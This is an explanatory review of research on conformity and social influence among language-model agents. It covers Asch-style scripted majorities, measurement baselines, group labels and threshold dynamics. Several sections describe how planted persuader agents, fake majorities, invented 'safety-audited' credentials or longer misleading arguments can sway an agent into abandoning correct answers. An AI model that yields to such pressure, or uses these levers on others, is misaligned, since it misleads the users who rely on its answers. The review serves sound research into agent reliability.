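# Social influence among language-model agents in group discussions: how opinions and negative sentiment spread

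## What it means for a language model to be influenced by a group

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. An *agent* is a language model with a role, a memory of the conversation, and turns in which to speak or act. When several agents share a conversation, each receives the others' messages before writing its own, and its message often differs from the one it would have written alone. Researchers call this social influence, a term they took from the psychology of human groups, along with many of their experimental designs. The influence can come from other agents or from people. It can change an agent's *opinion*, which here means the position the agent gives on a question, or the *sentiment* of its messages, which is their emotional tone, usually scored from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). An agent's *susceptibility* is how far its opinion or sentiment moves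 from what it would have expressed alone.

### How a discussion runs

In *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), for example, ten agents discuss one factual question for 16 rounds. They are named Alice to Jack and given characters such as historian or engineer. Each agent speaks once per round, in an order that the program reshuffles every round. Before each turn, the program gives the model a prompt containing the agent's name and character, the messages from the last five rounds and any messages from the current round. The model then writes a message, which the program adds to the shared transcript.

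All ten agents in a run use the same underlying model. In some runs, one or three of them are instructed to argue for a false answer. Any differences among the others come from their names and characters, their place in the speaking order, and chance. Agents can see only recent messages. By round seven they can no longer see a message from round one, so a claim survives a long discussion only if agents keep restating it.

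Other experiments are much shorter. Some have a single round in which agents see each other's answers and reply once. Others have no live discussion, and the experimenter writes the other participants' lines in advance.

### Influence through text alone

Between round one and round 16, a model's *context*, the text it receives when its turn comes, changes, while its parameters, the numbers set during training, stay the same. As Huang and colleagues write, "an agent's state is its context."

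Suppose an agent called Sol is asked which river is the longest in France. Asked alone, Sol correctly answers the Loire. In the group, Ira answers first and says it is the Seine. Noor agrees, and adds that the Seine runs through Paris and all the way to the sea. Sol then writes, "I was going to say the Loire, but you both make a good case for the Seine."

When Sol answered alone, the model received a description of Sol and the question. In the group, it also received two messages naming the Seine. A language model uses its whole context to compute a probability for each possible next word, and the two extra messages raised the probability of "Seine" at the expense of "Loire". If the model is asked again without those messages, it will usually answer "Loire".

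Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured this shift in six small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. For each multiple-choice question, they recorded the probability the model gave to a wrong option before (p₀) and after (p₁) they inserted six lines asserting that option. The shift, p₁ − p₀, averaged 0.21 when the lines were bare assertions of the form "The answer is B", and 0.37 when they were attributed to a panel of expert professors.

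### Four changes that look alike

Sol's *public statement*, the answer the group read, changed to "the Seine". The transcript alone doesn't show whether Sol's *private answer*, the one Sol would give if asked separately without the others seeing the reply, also changed.

An agent's tone can change while its opinion stays the same. Suppose Ira had written that anyone who went to school knows it is the Seine, and Sol had replied, "Fine. It's the Loire, if anybody cares." Sol has kept the right answer but picked up Ira's negative tone. Counting only answers would miss this change, and scoring only sentiment could lead researchers to mistake it for a change of opinion.

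Chance can also change agents' answers. Most systems choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, so two runs of the same discussion can end differently even if no agent influences another. This can happen even at temperature zero. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used that setting to test GPT-4o, a commercial model (one offered only as a service, with its parameters kept private). They asked it each of 198 hard science questions three times, with identical wording and no other agents involved. When they compared the answers to each question in pairs, 22.4% of the pairs disagreed. Researchers who run each condition once and count the differences will mistake some of this variation for social influence.

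### The conformity rate and its baseline

*Conformity* is narrower than influence and means giving up one's own answer for the majority's. If Noor's remark about the sea changed Sol's answer, that is better called *persuasion*, whether or not the argument was good. If Sol then passes the answer "the Seine" on to a fourth agent that never read Ira's or Noor's messages, that is *contagion*. If the experimenter had told Ira to push the Seine from the start, Ira was a *planted persuader*.

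The *conformity rate* is a simple fraction:

conformity rate = (trials in which the agent drops its solitary answer for the majority's) ÷ (all trials)

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani define conformity this way in *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026). An early study, *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measures how often a model that has seen the majority's answer adopts it, and how often the model keeps its own first answer. The two shares need not add up to 100%, because the model sometimes gives a third answer that nobody proposed. For factual questions, Zhu and colleagues kept only those that the model had first answered correctly, so every switch to the majority's answer was from a correct answer to a wrong one.

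Suppose an agent answers 100 questions alone, then sees several other agents all give the same different answer to each one, and switches to their answer on 30. Its raw conformity rate is 30%. If it also changes 8 answers when asked the questions again with no other agents present, the no-influence baseline is 8%. Subtracting that baseline leaves 22 percentage points attributable to the group.

The baseline in that subtraction should count the same event as the test, which is a change to the majority's answer. If only 3 of the 8 baseline changes were to that answer, the right difference is 27 points. The size of the group's effect also depends on which questions changed. The agent was steady on 92 questions. The group moved 22 of those 92 answers (24%) if all 8 unsteady ones are among the 30 that changed in the test, and 30 of them (33%) if none is.

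The two methods can give very different estimates, as they do on data from Hao and colleagues. Five copies of GPT-4o answered a large set of exam questions, and the researchers kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 pairs of agent and question. The agent changed its answer in 37.0% of pairs when simply told to reconsider, and in 46.9% after seeing the others' answers. Subtracting the first rate from the second attributes about 10 percentage points to the group. But of the 3,277 pairs in which the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone, 29.3% switched to another agent's answer after seeing the others'. The estimates differ so much because in 581 pairs the agent changed its answer when reconsidering alone but kept it after seeing the others' answers, whether through influence or chance, and subtraction cancels these pairs against the switches. The 29.3% is probably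 somewhat high, since an agent that kept its answer in one call might have changed it in the next regardless of the group.

Baselines also do not carry over from one study to another, because they vary with the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same exam benchmark, the share of answers changed on reconsideration ranged from 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus. On the science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider.

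A group's measured influence also depends on what counts as "no influence". In Hu and Qu's experiments, a request to double-check overturned 10.3% of correct answers, six unattributed lines repeating a wrong answer overturned 66.5%, and the expert panel overturned 79.4%. The panel's effect is therefore 69 percentage points when compared with the plain request, but 13 when compared with the unattributed lines. The larger difference measures the effect of the inserted text, and the smaller one measures how much attributing it to experts adds. Only the smaller difference is social in any strict sense, but many conformity tests report something closer to the larger one.

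### Asch's line experiment

Most of these tests are modeled on experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the early 1950s. Asch (1956) describes the procedure in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. A group of male college students sat in a classroom and said aloud, one after another, which of three lines matched a fourth in length. All but one were working for the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 comparisons they all gave the same wrong answer, off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real subject sat second to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he spoke. Asch had told the others not to stare at him or act surprised.

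People who compare the lengths of lines alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch (1955) reports in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that 123 subjects facing a group that unanimously gave the wrong answer went along with it in 36.8% of their judgments. About a quarter of the subjects never did, and some did almost every time. One opponent had little effect (3.6% errors), two had more (13.6%) and three had nearly the full effect (31.8%), after which extra opponents added little. A single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to a quarter of their level without one. The figures that most often appear in work on language models are about 32% errors under a unanimous majority and about 5.5% with one ally, for which Soffer and colleagues cite Asch's first report, from 1951.

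The result has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern for *The power of social influence* and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid people for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. Retellings tend to leave out that most answers in all of these studies were still right.

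Researchers have since rebuilt Asch's design in text for language models, most recently for six frontier models in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). Asch could mostly ignore the baseline error rate because people working alone hardly ever got the lines wrong, but a language model's baseline error rate can be larger than the group's effect.

### Following for information and following to fit in

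When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, those who had yielded to the group gave different reasons. Some had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others went along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results, or to hide what they thought was a defect in themselves.

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave these motives the names that psychologists still use. *Informational influence* leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". *Normative influence* leads a person to conform to what others expect. To pull them apart, Deutsch and Gerard changed who could see the answer. Subjects who sat face to face with the group made 7.1 errors in its direction, out of 24 chances. Behind partitions, pressing buttons, they made 5.9. When the anonymous subjects believed that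 their group was competing for theatre tickets, the figure rose to 12.5. So the wish to fit in had a real effect, but much of the yielding survived anonymity. (Many subjects had not grasped that they were anonymous, so the true drop was probably bigger.)

The informational reading is easier to support for a language model. In Hu and Qu's experiment, lines of text with no speaker overturned two thirds of the models' correct answers, even though there was nobody to please. Hu and Qu use "conformity" only to name a pattern of revised answers and make no claim about human-like thinking. A prior commitment also seems to restrain a model much less than it restrains a person. When Deutsch and Gerard had their face-to-face subjects first write each judgment on a sheet that nobody would collect, errors fell from 7.1 to 1.7. The models also had their own first answers in the context, but still abandoned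 them. The comparison is loose because exam questions are harder than judging the lengths of lines.

### Compliance and private acceptance

Influence also varies in depth. *Compliance* is agreeing in public without changing one's private answer. *Private acceptance* means that the new answer remains even away from the group. If Sol writes "the Seine" to the others but still answers "the Loire" when asked separately, Sol has complied. Normative pressure tends to produce compliance and informational pressure tends to produce acceptance, though neither link is strict. For example, an agent can take an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with them.

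*Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* explains that experimenters have usually compared one set of people who answer in public with another set who answer in private, so differences between the people also affect the result. With an agent, the experimenter can ask for a private answer without affecting the discussion, by copying the context, putting the question in a separate call and discarding the reply. Huang and colleagues do this after every round.

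The wording of the private question still matters. One study asked agents to answer based on their knowledge and on "what was discussed", which they could do by summarising the chat. It therefore also asked separately what each agent believed and what the group had settled on. Even then, a private answer is only what the model produces from its context at that moment, and it may change again if the context changes.

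### Agents that check each other's work

Developers increasingly have agents review, debate and vote on each other's answers so that one can catch another's mistake. This works only if each agent brings some judgment of its own. If a second agent agrees mainly because the first one's answer is in its context, its agreement adds little evidence, but a vote still counts both answers equally. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) warns that a single badly calibrated agent can in this way lead a whole group away from a correct answer and leave it less reliable than any of its members. Training agents never to yield would also stop them from accepting corrections, so the paper measures resistance to wrong answers and receptivity to right ones separately. Discussion can also fail to improve answers when no bad agent is present.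 In the study by Hao and colleagues, the five copies of GPT-4o got 77.35% of all the exam questions right by voting, whether they first read each other's full reasoning or each reconsidered alone. The discussion used 57% more text.

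## Tests with scripted majorities

Researchers often test how far a group can sway one agent by writing the other members' messages themselves. Soffer and colleagues, for example, give a model a multiple-choice question and a list in which Participants 1 to 7 all answer C, then ask for its own answer. The seven participants are only lines of text, so the experimenter can remove one, make one disagree or make them all sound doubtful without changing the rest of the prompt. In a live discussion, changing one message also changes every reply to it, which makes it much harder to tell what caused a shift.

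### Agreement, tone and doubt

Zhu and colleagues used this design on four small open-weight models (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Gemma 2), with one to nine scripted peers. The questions covered exam subjects, obscure facts, counting and political opinions. The more peers gave the same answer, the more often the models adopted it. When the peers gave random wrong answers instead, adding more peers barely changed Llama 3's accuracy, so the loss of accuracy came from the peers' agreement.

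Tone mattered too. Peers who wrote "I think it is Kings" had more influence than peers who wrote only "Kings", and peers who sounded certain had more still. Hesitant peers had less influence on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but more on Mistral and Qwen2.

Llama 3 conformed most in the exam subjects where it was least accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. The models had also been less confident beforehand on the questions where they later conformed. Hu and Qu found a much weaker link between confidence and conformity in their six small models. Initial confidence barely predicted which answers would change (0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and repeated wrong statements overturned more than half of the answers that the models had given with over 99% confidence. Both results can be true, because confidence can differ by a statistically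 clear amount between two groups of questions and still be a poor predictor for any single question.

### Peers with a track record

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave the peers a track record. In their benchmark, BenchForm, a model answers 3,299 reasoning questions, each after six scripted peers have answered. In the simplest conditions, the peers all give the right answer or all give the same wrong one. In the Trust condition, they answer five earlier questions correctly and then the final question incorrectly. In the Doubt condition, they answer the earlier questions incorrectly and the final one correctly. Nobody tells the model which answers were correct.

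The first column of figures in the table shows the share of the model's wrong answers that it corrected after six peers gave the right answer. The other columns show the share of its right answers that it abandoned.

| Model | Corrected after right peers | Lost after wrong peers | Lost under Trust | Lost under Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
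| Llama3-8B | 70.9% | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Qwen2-7B followed the six peers almost regardless of what they said, while the larger Qwen2 model lost fewer than a third of its right answers. Llama3-70B's losses to wrong peers rose from 14.7% to 44.4% when those peers had a good track record. Its losses were even higher when peers with a bad track record gave correct answers, because it rejected them. These losses count every wrong answer, including ones that no peer proposed, so they are broader than a conformity rate.

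### How many peers it takes

Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority. In the Doubt condition, where the majority is right, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer because peers with a bad record agreed with it. Llama3-70B's rate fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six to three, which doesn't mean that a smaller majority won fewer converts. There were six peers throughout. The experimenters shrank the majority by reversing the roles of the other peers, so a "majority" of three is an even split between peers who used to be wrong and peers who used to be right.

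The largest single change came when the number of agreeing peers fell from six to five, much as having one ally led many of Asch's subjects to stop conforming. But Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% with one dissenter, and Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can increase conformity. They label this a Trust result, but 30.0% is the model's Doubt rate in their table. If this is a Doubt result, a simpler explanation is that the model believed the dissenter because it was the only peer with a good record.

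Adding speakers also has a fairly small effect in Hu and Qu's data, and the overall pattern is inconsistent with vote counting. In two of the models they tested, one named speaker with a wrong answer overturned 51.3% of correct answers, and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. A single line asserting the wrong answer, attributed to no speaker, overturned 91.6%, but six copies of that line overturned only 74.7%.

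### Remedies

Zhu and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first, Devil's Advocate, added one more peer with a different wrong answer. This made the models that conformed most, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, noticeably more independent. The second, Question Distillation, replaced the list of identical answers with a single sentence stating that every earlier participant had chosen B. This also reduced conformity, though the sentence contains the same information as the list.

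Weng and colleagues rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a question, to describe an independent thinker. The share of correct answers that the models kept under both Trust and Doubt rose by about 11 percentage points in each of two models, reaching 40.0% in Llama3-70B and 68.6% in Qwen2-72B. But the models also accepted fewer correct answers from their peers, so part of the gain came from a general resistance to changing answers. Asking the model to double-check its answer worked better for Llama3-70B, whose loss under Trust fell from 44.4% to 22.8%. Qwen2-72B often responded to the same request by dropping its own answer and joining the majority, and its loss under Trust rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

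### The point at which a model switches

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how much disagreement it takes to change a model's answer. They told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it had earlier answered "yes" (or "no") to a question about green energy, vaccination or responsible AI, and that a certain percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. They raised that percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of ten and ran each case 30 times.

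The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve. It stayed low while few peers disagreed, climbed steeply over a narrow range and then levelled off. Gemini typically reached a 50% chance of switching only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini, tested only on economic questions about green energy, reached it at 40 to 50% disagreement, so it sometimes gave up an answer that most of its peers shared.

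The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. When the question was about values ("Do you value the economic aspects of green energy?"), Gemini went from yes to no at 85% disagreement and from no to yes at 63%. When it was about attitudes, the order reversed. Gemini went from yes to no at 63% and from no to yes only at 93%. (One passage of the paper describes yes-to-no as the harder direction for an attitude question as well, but the measurements show the opposite.)

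Mehdizadeh and Hilbert relate this asymmetry to the extra weight that people give to negative information. The wording of the questions could also explain it. Two of the three attitude questions about green energy ask whether the model feels positive *because* of something, such as the financial benefits. Someone who likes green energy for other reasons should answer no and keep that answer. The third attitude question contains no "because", and its thresholds are nearly equal, at 67% and 72%.

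### When dissent grows one agent at a time

Thresholds in individual agents have odd consequences for a group. Suppose eleven agents discuss a yes/no question, and each switches its answer whenever at least 70% of its ten peers disagree with it. All of them start at yes, and dissenters appear one by one.

With four or fewer dissenters, each dissenter faces at least seven opponents and goes back to yes. Dissent can grow past four only if something other than the group, such as an instruction, keeps the dissenters from switching back. With five or six dissenters, nobody on either side faces seven opponents, so the split is stable. With seven dissenters, the four agents still on yes face seven opponents each, and all of them switch.

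If the threshold is 45%, roughly what it was for GPT-4o-mini, splits near the middle are no longer stable. With five or six dissenters, every agent faces at least five opponents, enough to make it change sides, so the outcome depends on which agent happens to speak next.

In real curves, the chance of switching rises gradually with the number of dissenters, so the stable split is less stable than it looks. Suppose there are five dissenters, and each of the six agents on yes has a 10% chance of switching in a given round. The chance that at least one of them switches is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, and each switch increases the pressure on those still on yes. In a test of a single agent, the same 10% would count as good resistance.

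Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran simulations with 100 agents, using the question about green energy's financial benefits. On that question, an agent switched to no when 55% of the agents it saw disagreed with it, but to yes only when 95% did. When 80 agents started on no and 20 on yes, the group became unanimous within about five rounds in all ten communication networks tested. When 80 started on yes and 20 on no, the network in which every agent sees all the others never reached agreement. In that network, an agent in the minority sees 80 of the 99 others disagree, or 81%, which is enough to move it to no but not to yes. A simple lattice, where each agent sees only its neighbours, did reach agreement from the same starting split, probably because nearly all the neighbours of some "no" agents were on yes.

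De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found S-shaped curves in nine models across 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They also showed that a group's initial split of opinion can determine which opinion it settles on. In one experiment, 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B chose between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex. When they started evenly split, they always settled on self-identification, but when 90% started on biological sex, virtually every run ended there. A model's own preference can also override the initial split. The same agents always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, however few supported it at first.

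### A vote with no right answer

When a question has a correct answer, a model might follow its peers because they could know it. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to remove that reason. They told each of six models that it was at a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and told it that several colleagues preferred the other. They varied one further sentence, telling the model either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each person's name and vote.

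When four colleagues disagreed with them, four of the six models changed their vote more often if the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot alone, but it followed its colleagues far more often when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not respond to any of the conditions, including a statement that the colleagues had inspected the room's wall colour and lighting.

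The colleagues' opinions were identical under both ballots, so the difference can't come from anything the colleagues knew about the fruit. This is the clearest sign in the scripted tests of something like normative influence. Hu and Qu found that most of the effect occurs without a speaker, and that labelling wrong answers as coming from numbered people reduced the share of correct answers lost by about nine percentage points. Their findings don't conflict with the ballot result, because their prompts never mentioned that anyone would see the model's reply.

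The evidence is still limited. The prompts that Bito and colleagues print all concern the same trivial choice, on which giving way has no consequences. They repeated each prompt 120 times, but ran three of the models at temperature zero and two at 0.1, so most of the repeats are probably near copies and the effective sample is much smaller. In Llama 3.1 70B, the sentence about the public ballot and the sentence about inspecting the room shifted the model's internal activity in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers. Bito and colleagues take this as a hint of two separate mechanisms, but two sentences with different meanings might well have this effect anyway.

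### Near and distant answers in frontier models

Most of the models discussed so far are old or small. In October 2026, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested six recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*. They had each model fill the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to learn which words it would choose without suggestions. Then the model chose from four words, first alone and then after 1, 2, 5 or 10 scripted participants had all picked a word that it had chosen less often.

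With ten participants, the model's use of the participants' word rose by an average of 49 percentage points if the model already wrote that word often, though less often than its favourite. The rise was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, 24 points for one less closely related in meaning, and zero for one with a quite different meaning.

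One of the sentences describes hikers climbing towards a ______ view. When answering alone, GPT-6 Sol never picked "spectacular" over "breathtaking". After two participants had picked "spectacular", it picked that word too 99% of the time. It never picked "obstructed", even after ten participants had.

Ten participants had no more influence than five. The average shift changed by less than three points between those group sizes, and individual models sometimes shifted less with ten. When GPT-6 Sol answered alone, it never chose "indiscriminate" to describe the destruction of the rainforest. It chose that word 64% of the time after two participants had chosen it, 49% after five and 29% after ten. Many identical answers may look more like a trick than like a group of people, but the experiment doesn't test this.

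The distant words are the closest match to Asch's lines, where the majority was plainly wrong. His subjects agreed with the majority in about a third of their judgments, but these models almost never did. They differed just as much from the small models in Hu and Qu's tests, which gave up correct exam answers. That second difference could be due to the newer models or the easier task, and no study has yet tested both kinds of model on both kinds of question.

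Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe a model's move to a word it already uses as informational influence, and a move to a word it had never written as closer to normative influence. These labels seem strained, because swapping "delicious" for "appetizing" is a small change, and near-indifference between the words explains it as well as pressure does. They also suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model far from its own view. This worry is reasonable given their results, but they tested only single steps.

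### When following is sensible

A model that changes its answer after six others disagree may be right to do so. Suppose it is 90% sure of its answer to a yes/no question, and each of the six peers is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The odds on its own answer are 9 to 1. Each peer multiplies the odds on the other answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so all six multiply them by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4. The peers' answer then has a 56% chance of being right, and the model should switch. But if the six peers are copies of one model and share all its mistakes, they provide only as much evidence as one peer. The multiplier is then 1.5, the peers' answer has a 14% chance of being right, and the model should keep its own.

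Scripted prompts rarely specify how accurate the peers are or whether they worked independently, so there is no correct rate of conformity to compare a model with. Zhu and colleagues count every switch in their factual tests as an error, even though the model has no confirmation that its first answer was right.

One partial answer is to run the test in both directions. In Hu and Qu's experiment, six unattributed lines corrected 63.1% of wrong answers when the lines were right, and overturned 66.5% of right answers when they were wrong. With a panel of experts, the figures were 78.4% and 79.4%. A model that weighed the lines against its own knowledge would change its answer more often when it had been wrong, since it should have been less sure of those answers. These small models did not show this pattern, but some larger ones did. Qwen2-72B corrected 56.1% of its wrong answers when its peers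 were right and abandoned 28.9% of its right answers when they were wrong. Llama3.1-405B changed its answers less often in both cases but was more selective, with 29.0% corrected and 10.0% abandoned. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark, KAIROS, that reports separately how often a model uses its peers to correct an error and how often it keeps a right answer.

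*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter design that stated how accurate each source was. Nine models each received one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers. In a medical case, for example, the symptom and each adviser pointed to the right diagnosis two times in three. If two advisers contradicted the symptom, the model should have sided with them. The stated accuracies determine how confident the model should be, so the researchers could calculate how much weight it gave each source, with 1 being the correct weight.

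The models gave the advisers too little weight in the medical task (about 0.66, with 67% accuracy) and in an investment task (about 0.71, with 70% accuracy). In a legal task, where the clue and the advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave the advisers a weight of about 1.55 and their own clue 0.81. Zhong and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty adds something like normative pressure to an otherwise rational process.

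The data don't fully support that reading. One adviser in the legal task should have multiplied the odds by 1.2 but multiplied them by about 1.4. The correct multipliers were 2.0 in the medical task and 2.3 in the investment task, and the models used about 1.6 and 1.8. They gave too much weight to weak advice and too little to strong advice, as they would if they made too little use of the stated accuracy. This doesn't explain why they gave less weight to their own equally weak clue, so the advisers may also have had some extra influence. The legal task also differed from the others in its story and wording, and either could have affected the results.

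### What a script leaves out

The other participants in these tests are scripted, so a model that sees seven of them choose C can't ask them why, point out their mistake or change anyone's mind. The tests therefore measure only the group's influence on the agent. In a live discussion, the agent could also influence the group. By keeping its correct answer for one more turn, it might persuade the next speaker and prevent the majority that the experimenter wrote into the prompt from forming.

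For the same reason, a scripted rate is weak evidence of how often such errors happen in practice. It measures how likely a model is to give way when everyone else has already agreed on the same wrong answer, but not how often agents reach such agreement by themselves. Weng and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that real agents may not see the others' answers before giving their own.

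The simulations by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert and by De Marzo and colleagues go further, because each agent's answer becomes part of what the others see next. The agents still learn only which side the others are on and exchange no arguments. Most of the scripted tests also accept only a letter, a word or a vote as a reply, so the tone of a message cannot change.

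## Who is speaking, what they argue and who is listening

Most of the scripted peers described so far were numbered participants who gave an answer and little else. In a working system, an agent may know who sent each message and can read the sender's reasons, and the agents may run on different models. Researchers have varied the speaker, the argument and the listener separately to find out how much each matters.

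### Labels on the peers

Soffer and colleagues tested whether a label changes the influence of an answer. They gave nine tasks, including a text version of Asch's line-comparison test, science questions and logic puzzles, to 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answered alone, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right. They then asked each question again in a fresh prompt that showed seven participants all choosing the same wrong option. Without labels, the models switched to that option in 13.3% of trials.

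In the labelled versions, one sentence identified the model's group, and a group name appeared beside each participant's answer. The model might be in Group Blue with participants from Group Blue or Group Green, an AI assistant with other AI assistants or human participants, or a Llama model with Llama or GPT models. On average, conformity rose to 16.7% when all seven participants came from the model's own group (an in-group majority) and fell to 7.6% when all seven came from the other group (an out-group majority).

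The colours carry no information about anyone's ability, yet they produced the largest drop in conformity, to 4.2% for an out-group majority. A majority from another model family brought it down to 6.9%. The models followed seven AI assistants in 17.4% of trials and seven humans in 11.8%, which is too close to 13.3% to count as a drop. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take people's input seriously may keep them from giving less weight to human answers. They also point out that a model may assume unlabelled participants are human, in which case the human label changes nothing.

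The design follows an experiment on people, *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990). Soffer and colleagues report that people's public conformity to a plainly wrong answer was 58% with an in-group majority and 8% with an out-group majority, against a baseline of 32%. In percentage points, the effects on people are several times larger than those on the models. Relative to the baseline, the gap between people and models is smaller on the out-group side, where people's conformity fell by three quarters and the models' by about two thirds with the colour labels.

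Soffer and colleagues call the drop "out-group divergence", which is a little strong. The models had answered all of these questions correctly alone, so the rate should have been near zero if the majority had no influence. It was 4.2%, so the models still sometimes followed the other group, but much less often.

### When one peer is right

In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer removed most of the conformity. An unlabelled ally barely changed these models' average conformity (13.3% without one, 14.1% with one). With an ally, the four largest models conformed slightly less, and five of the others conformed more.

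With labels, the ally's effect depended on the ally's group. The table shows how often the models adopted the majority's wrong answer, averaged over the three kinds of label.

| Majority | How the model answers | No ally | In-group ally | Out-group ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | At once | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Out-group | At once | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| In-group | After reasoning | 8.1% | 7.1% | 8.0% |
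| Out-group | After reasoning | 5.6% | 3.9% | 5.3% |

The 21.4% figure is odd because the models became more likely to follow their own group to the wrong answer when an outsider gave the right one. This happened even when the outsider was a human among six AI assistants, though the rise was smallest in that case (from 17.4% to 20.0%).

The models may have treated an outsider's support for an answer as evidence against it. Alternatively, a lone outsider may have made the group labels more noticeable and so strengthened the in-group's influence. Adding an outsider who gives a different wrong answer could help to distinguish these explanations, because it should raise conformity only if the second is right.

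When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, conformity to an unlabelled majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. The effects of the labels also shrank, and most were no longer statistically significant. Soffer and colleagues are cautious about this as a remedy, because written reasoning often omits the cues that affected the answer, and reasoning can also make a model less willing to accept a correct majority.

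They also replaced the group names with safety credentials, such as "safety-audited agent" and "unaudited agent". When the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, the model followed a wrong majority in 19.6% of trials if the majority had the credential and in 6.2% if it didn't. The highest rate in the study, 35.8%, came when the majority had the credential and a single correct ally lacked it.

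### When a label should count

Discounting a source by its label can be rational. Suppose a question has four options and a peer is right 70% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. The peer picks each wrong option 10% of the time, so a vote for C should multiply the odds of C against each other option by 7. If the peer's label indicates an accuracy of 40%, the peer picks each wrong option 20% of the time and the multiplier falls to 2. At 25%, the peer is guessing and the multiplier is 1, so the listener should ignore the vote. The vote should count against C only if the peer's accuracy is below 25%.

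By this standard, the colour labels should have had no effect. A safety audit should have had little effect, since it concerns an agent's conduct and the questions were about subjects such as plant biology. Real model families do differ in accuracy, so a family label could be informative. But models from one family probably share many mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. That is a reason for a model to discount a majority from its own family, but most of the models gave such majorities more weight.

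The models' behaviour is partly defensible, because a prompt that assigns a reader to Group Blue and labels every answer by colour implies that the colours matter. A person might draw the same conclusion. Whatever the cause, the labels in these tests were only words in a prompt, so anyone who could write them could change an agent's answer without offering any evidence. Soffer and colleagues therefore recommend that agents commit to an answer before they see anyone else's, and that systems verify identities outside the model.

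### Longer, cleverer and more stylish arguments

The participants in that study answered with only a letter. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied peers who also gave reasons. A *representative agent*, which makes the final decision for a user, read the answers and arguments of five peers. Some peers tried to solve the problem, and others were told to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, choosing software tools, and short passages about people that invite a stereotyped answer.

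Most representatives coped with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Part of this loss is expected, because each misleading peer replaced one that might have been right.

The researchers then varied the model behind the misleading peers. When the representative ran on Qwen2.5 7B, three misleading peers lowered its accuracy more when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A 14B representative did better when its misleading peers ran on the 7B model. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the representative saw no titles or credentials and could judge the peers only by their text. In several tasks, peers running on Qwen2.5 14B lowered the accuracy of Qwen representatives more than peers running on GPT-4o did, possibly because their text resembled the representatives' own.

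With a single misleading peer, accuracy also fell in most tasks as the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. On the passages about people, the 7B representative lost three or four percentage points. The 14B representative lost about ten when the passage contained the answer and almost nothing when it didn't. Three paragraphs can also hold more reasons than one sentence, so the experiment doesn't show whether the added length or the added reasons lowered accuracy. Padding a one-sentence argument with text that adds no reasons would test this.

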